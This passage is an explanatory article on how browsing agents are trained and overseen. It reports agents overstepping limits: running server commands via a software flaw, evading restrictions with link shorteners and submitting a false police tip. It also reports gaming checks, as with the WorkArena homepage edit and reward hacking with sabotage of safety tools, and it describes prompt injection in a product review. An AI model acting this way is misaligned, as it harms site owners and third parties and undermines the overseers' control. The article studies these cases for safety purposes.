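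"End-to-end" means that a reward for the final result trains the whole sequence of searching and reasoning, though an imitation stage may come first. Neither paper states how many human recordings OpenAI used, if any, how it calculated rewards, or which websites its agent practiced on. They also don't describe how Google or Anthropic trains browsing agents. Both papers date from 2025, so they are a poor guide to how these companies train agents now.

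### Judges that can be fooled and sites that cannot be reset

An agent can learn to exploit its judge's mistakes during reinforcement learning, just as a policy can overoptimize a reward model.

Yang and colleagues saw this when they replaced GPT-4.1 with Qwen3-VL-8B as the training judge. The agent earned higher rewards in training but succeeded much less often in tests. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter judge on GPT-4.1's verdicts for 12,500 attempts. It agreed with GPT-4.1 on 89.8% of new attempts, and an agent trained with it averaged 68.3%, almost the same as with GPT-4.1. Using the trained judge saved about $545 in fees per training run.

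However, the new judge can agree with GPT-4.1 and still be wrong. On AgentRewardBench, a separate test of judges, about 27% of the attempts it passed were labeled failures. The recordings in that test came from other agents and lacked some of the information the judge had trained with, so it may do better on its own agent's attempts.

Live websites also interfere with training. Blocked access or other problems with the site or browser caused 51 of 100 failed attempts by OpenWebRL's finished agent. Counting such failures during training would discourage sensible actions. The team can exclude these attempts and avoid sites that repeatedly fail, but the agent then practices mainly on sites that allow automated visitors.

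An agent's own actions can spoil the environment too. In WorkArena, Vattikonda and colleagues gave their agents administrator rights. Instead of finding an order form through the catalog, one agent edited its homepage to add a direct link to the form. This passed the task's automated check, but the edit remained after the session, and later agents failed because the page had changed.

A research team can't undo what an agent does on someone else's website, as it can on its own test server. GRPO also assumes that every attempt in a group faces the same task. If the first of five attempts books a restaurant's last free table, the other four can't succeed, but training will still penalize them.

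## Are agents that imitate people easier to oversee?

An agent that only imitates people is somewhat easier to oversee, because its training gives it less reason to try things no person showed it. But this protection is weakest on unfamiliar pages, and recorded demonstrations seldom show how to respond to a trick or when to give up. The most practical safeguards, such as limits on what an agent can do and a person who can step in, work however the agent was trained.

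### The case for imitation

Behavior cloning trains an agent to copy what people did, while reinforcement learning strengthens any behavior that led to reward, which can include a harmful shortcut that no demonstrator used.

Nakano and colleagues write in their discussion of live web access that if WebGPT had been able to fill in forms, it could have edited Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source for its answer. They thought reinforcement learning would probably reinforce this behavior if the model ever did it by chance, even if no demonstrator had.

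The WorkArena agent has since done something similar in a test environment, editing its own homepage to make its task easier. There is also evidence from programming, where an experimental Anthropic model began hiding its intentions and sabotaging safety tools without being trained or instructed to, according to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*. Anthropic's November 2025 paper traces this to reward hacking, which means earning reward without doing the task as intended.

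Best-of-n is safer than reinforcement learning in that it limits how much more likely a harmful act can become. If a cloned model does something harmful in a share p of its attempts, the chance that at least one of n attempts includes it is at most n × p. With 64 attempts, a one-in-a-million chance becomes at most 64 in a million. Reinforcement learning has no such fixed limit, because each update can build on the last. With best-of-n, however, even the 63 discarded attempts have real effects if the agent can place orders or send messages.

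Nakano and colleagues also argue that WebGPT is more transparent than GPT-3. A developer can inspect its whole browsing session, and a reader can follow its references to judge an answer.

### What imitation does not prevent

An agent cloned from human demonstrations starts as a pretrained model, whose training text describes many actions that no demonstrator took. The fact that no demonstrator took an action is therefore a weak guarantee that the agent won't, especially once a mistake takes it to a page unlike those in the recordings.

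Nakano and colleagues considered the risk from WebGPT's actions very low because its browser was restricted and its abilities were limited, not because it imitated people. Later agents that can fill in forms lack the protection of such a browser, even if they learned entirely from people.

Inspecting a session also takes time. If a reviewer spends five seconds on each action, an average WebGPT session of 34 actions takes about three minutes. Checking 64 attempts of 100 actions each would take almost nine hours.

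The log also records what the agent did but not why. Written reasoning may help, but an agent trained on reasoning added after the demonstrations were recorded, as OpenCUA was, may learn to give plausible reasons for bad clicks as well as good ones.

### Do references make answers easier to check?

References spare a reader from researching every claim, but a set of accurate quotations can still be misleading. For example, a model asked whether a supplement improves sleep could quote the one study that found a benefit, omit five that found none, and still have support for every sentence in its answer.

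Nakano and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure encourages this kind of selection. The incentive comes from the human comparisons, not the demonstrations. Pure behavior cloning would encourage it less, but would also omit the training signal that made WebGPT better than its demonstrators.

The WebGPT paper predicts that the problem will get worse as models become more capable and questions more subjective. It suggests debate as one remedy, with models trained to find evidence both for and against a claim.

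"WebGPT: Browser-assisted question-answering with human feedback" describes the model's tendency to accept the assumptions in a question as an early sign of the problem. The paper's small test of differently worded questions only partly supports this. Questions that assumed a false belief, such as "Why did the government fake the moon landing?", seemed to draw more inaccurate answers, but the wording had no clear effect on whether the model endorsed the belief. Models of all three sizes rejected the false belief more often than they endorsed it, and larger models rejected it more often than smaller ones.

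Readers can also miss errors even when they have the sources in front of them. Nakano and colleagues did not directly test whether WebGPT invented fewer facts than GPT-3, because labelers had trouble spotting subtle inventions. WebGPT's inventions typically arose when it paraphrased or combined sources, so finding one means comparing the answer closely with the quotations. Imitation can also lead a model to repeat a common misconception, which a reviewer who shares it won't notice.

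References may also make readers less careful. Nakano and colleagues warn that citations make WebGPT's answers look more authoritative, and that people already tend to rely too much on automated systems, a problem known as automation bias. A more accurate system could therefore mislead readers more often. As an invented example, suppose that 40% of a system's answers are wrong without references and readers believe 30% of the wrong ones, so they are misled 12% of the time. If references cut the error rate to 25% but readers believe 60% of the wrong answers, they are misled 15% of the time. The WebGPT team did not measure how much users relied on the system's answers.

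### Situations the demonstrators never faced

Some web pages contain text written to take control of an agent, an attack known as prompt injection. For example, a product review might include instructions to ignore the task and send the user's address to a stranger. A human shopper would know not to follow them. Sessions recorded on ordinary pages contain no such text, so an agent can't learn from them to ignore it.

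Harmful user requests are a related problem, because ordinary demonstrations don't show anyone refusing a task. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three open models on harmless web tasks and then gave them harmful ones.

| Model | Harmful tasks completed, before | Harmful tasks completed, after | Refused, before | Refused, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
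| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 23.8% | 61.9% | 31.8% | 7.9% |
| GLM-4, 9 billion | 27.0% | 54.0% | 3.2% | 4.8% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 14.3% | 57.1% | 3.2% | 12.7% |

Much of the increase in completed harmful tasks probably comes from greater skill, though Hahm and colleagues describe it as misalignment. GLM-4 and Qwen refused slightly more often after training but still completed far more harmful tasks. Llama's refusals fell by 24 percentage points while its completions rose by 38, so fewer refusals can explain at most 24 of those 38 points. Training on harmless demonstrations made all three models more useful to someone with a harmful aim.

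Llama could still refuse. When the researchers made its responses begin with "I can't", it refused every harmful web task, but its success on ordinary tasks fell from 22.4% to 10.3%. They then had another model search for better openings. The openings it found raised refusals substantially and had little effect on ordinary tasks.

The experiment did not compare human demonstrations with other training data, so it does not show whether imitating people is better or worse than imitating models. It also did not test the effect of hostile text on web pages.

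### When do people step in?

*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan et al., 2026) presents CowCorpus, a dataset of 400 recorded sessions in which 20 people supervised a GPT-4o agent in a shared browser. Each person did 10 tasks from Mind2Web and 10 of their own. The agent highlighted the action it proposed, and the person could let it continue, pause it or take over. On average, people took 1.6 of the 8.7 steps in the Mind2Web tasks and 0.9 of the 7.0 steps in their own.

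People often stepped in because the agent had chosen the wrong element, acted too soon or become stuck in a loop. Others had left something out of their instructions. For example, they asked for toothpaste without naming a brand, then saw the agent choosing one they didn't want. Some stopped the agent before it could make a mistake they could not undo.

The researchers grouped the participants by when and how much they intervened:

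- Hands-off users rarely stepped in.
- Takeover users stepped in seldom and late, and then tended to finish the task themselves.
- Hands-on users stepped in often and regularly passed control back and forth.
- Collaborative users stepped in earlier and briefly, then returned control to the agent.

The team set the number of groups at four, and 20 people are too few to show how common each pattern is.

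Guo and colleagues then trained models to predict whether a user would step in at each agent action. They left out the hands-off group, which had no interventions to predict. Users stepped in at 37 of the 251 steps in the test. The counts below are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Predictor | Interventions caught | False alarms | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicts "no intervention" | 0 of 37 | 0 | 85.3% |
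| GPT-4o, prompted | 8 of 37 | 36 | 74.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, prompted | 12 of 37 | 55 | 68.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 16 of 37 | 59 | 68.1% |
| Gemma, 27 billion parameters, fine-tuned | 8 of 37 | 8 | 85.3% |

The fine-tuned model gave far fewer false alarms than the prompted ones, but it missed 29 of the 37 interventions. Overall, it was no more accurate than a program that never predicts an intervention. The paper's headline improvement of 61 to 63 points compares the trained models with the same models before training. Untrained Gemma predicted an intervention at about 88% of steps, so it was usually wrong.

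In a user study, the agent asked for help only when a smaller trained model predicted that the user would step in. Sixteen people gave this agent an average rating 36.8% higher than the earlier version's. Only four of them had used both versions. The other twelve were new, and the researchers compared their ratings with the original participants' ratings of the earlier version. Differences between the groups may therefore explain part of the gain.

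The study also measured satisfaction rather than safety. Participants rated effort, control, speed and similar qualities, but the researchers did not report whether participants caught more of the agent's mistakes. People may prefer an agent that interrupts less even if it lets more errors through. The smaller model identified only about 22% of interventions before the team adapted it to each user group.

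### What current agents do on real websites

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed actions that its Claude models had taken during tests and internal use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers four kinds of behavior:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
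- using link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool for fetching pages

Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact.

In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On July 18 it reached a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and used the police tip form to say it might have information. It also claimed to have seen someone matching the description, although the site gave no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) gives the model's instructions, which prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms.

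Being able to inspect an agent's session is of little use for oversight until a person or a program does so. The police learned of Claude's false tip only when Anthropic told them on October 7, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam. Anthropic could quote the message, so it had a record of what the model wrote, but almost 12 weeks passed before it warned the police.

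Anthropic trains Claude with reinforcement learning as well as imitation, so these incidents can't show whether imitation made such behavior more or less likely.

Both kinds of training could contribute. Anthropic describes most of the cases as "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. A reward for finished tasks could encourage this, because the agent gets no reward for stopping. But many demonstration datasets keep only successful sessions, so a clone is also trained on few examples of people giving up when a site blocks them. The false tip could also have come from imitation, since recordings contain many examples of people filling in and submitting forms. A recording of clicks doesn't capture a person's knowledge that they shouldn't practice on a murder investigation.

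Anthropic is changing its training in response, and it has turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior. It has built a classifier to detect attempts to escape a test environment and unexpected internet access. When the classifier detects either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Nakano and colleagues argued in 2021 that more capable models should need stronger evidence of safety before they get web access, even during training.

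### Consent and privacy

Recordings of people using their own accounts could teach agents about situations that public pages don't cover, but they also expose the most private information. A recorded inbox contains names and messages from people who never agreed to take part. Tools that save a page's whole DOM, such as WebChain's, can also store text that never appeared on the screen.

WebGPT's contractors mostly answered assigned questions in a purpose-built browser, so their sessions probably revealed little about their private lives. CowCorpus participants installed an extension in their own browsers and chose half of their tasks. After each task, they saw a summary and decided whether to download and share the log. They could try a task up to three times and choose which attempt to submit. These choices gave them control over their data but may have removed some of the failures most useful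 for studying oversight.

Scribe keeps ScribeAgent's training recordings private, which limits exposure but prevents outside researchers from checking what the recordings contain. Having agents practice on replica websites, like those built for Fara-1.5, reduces the need for recordings from real accounts.
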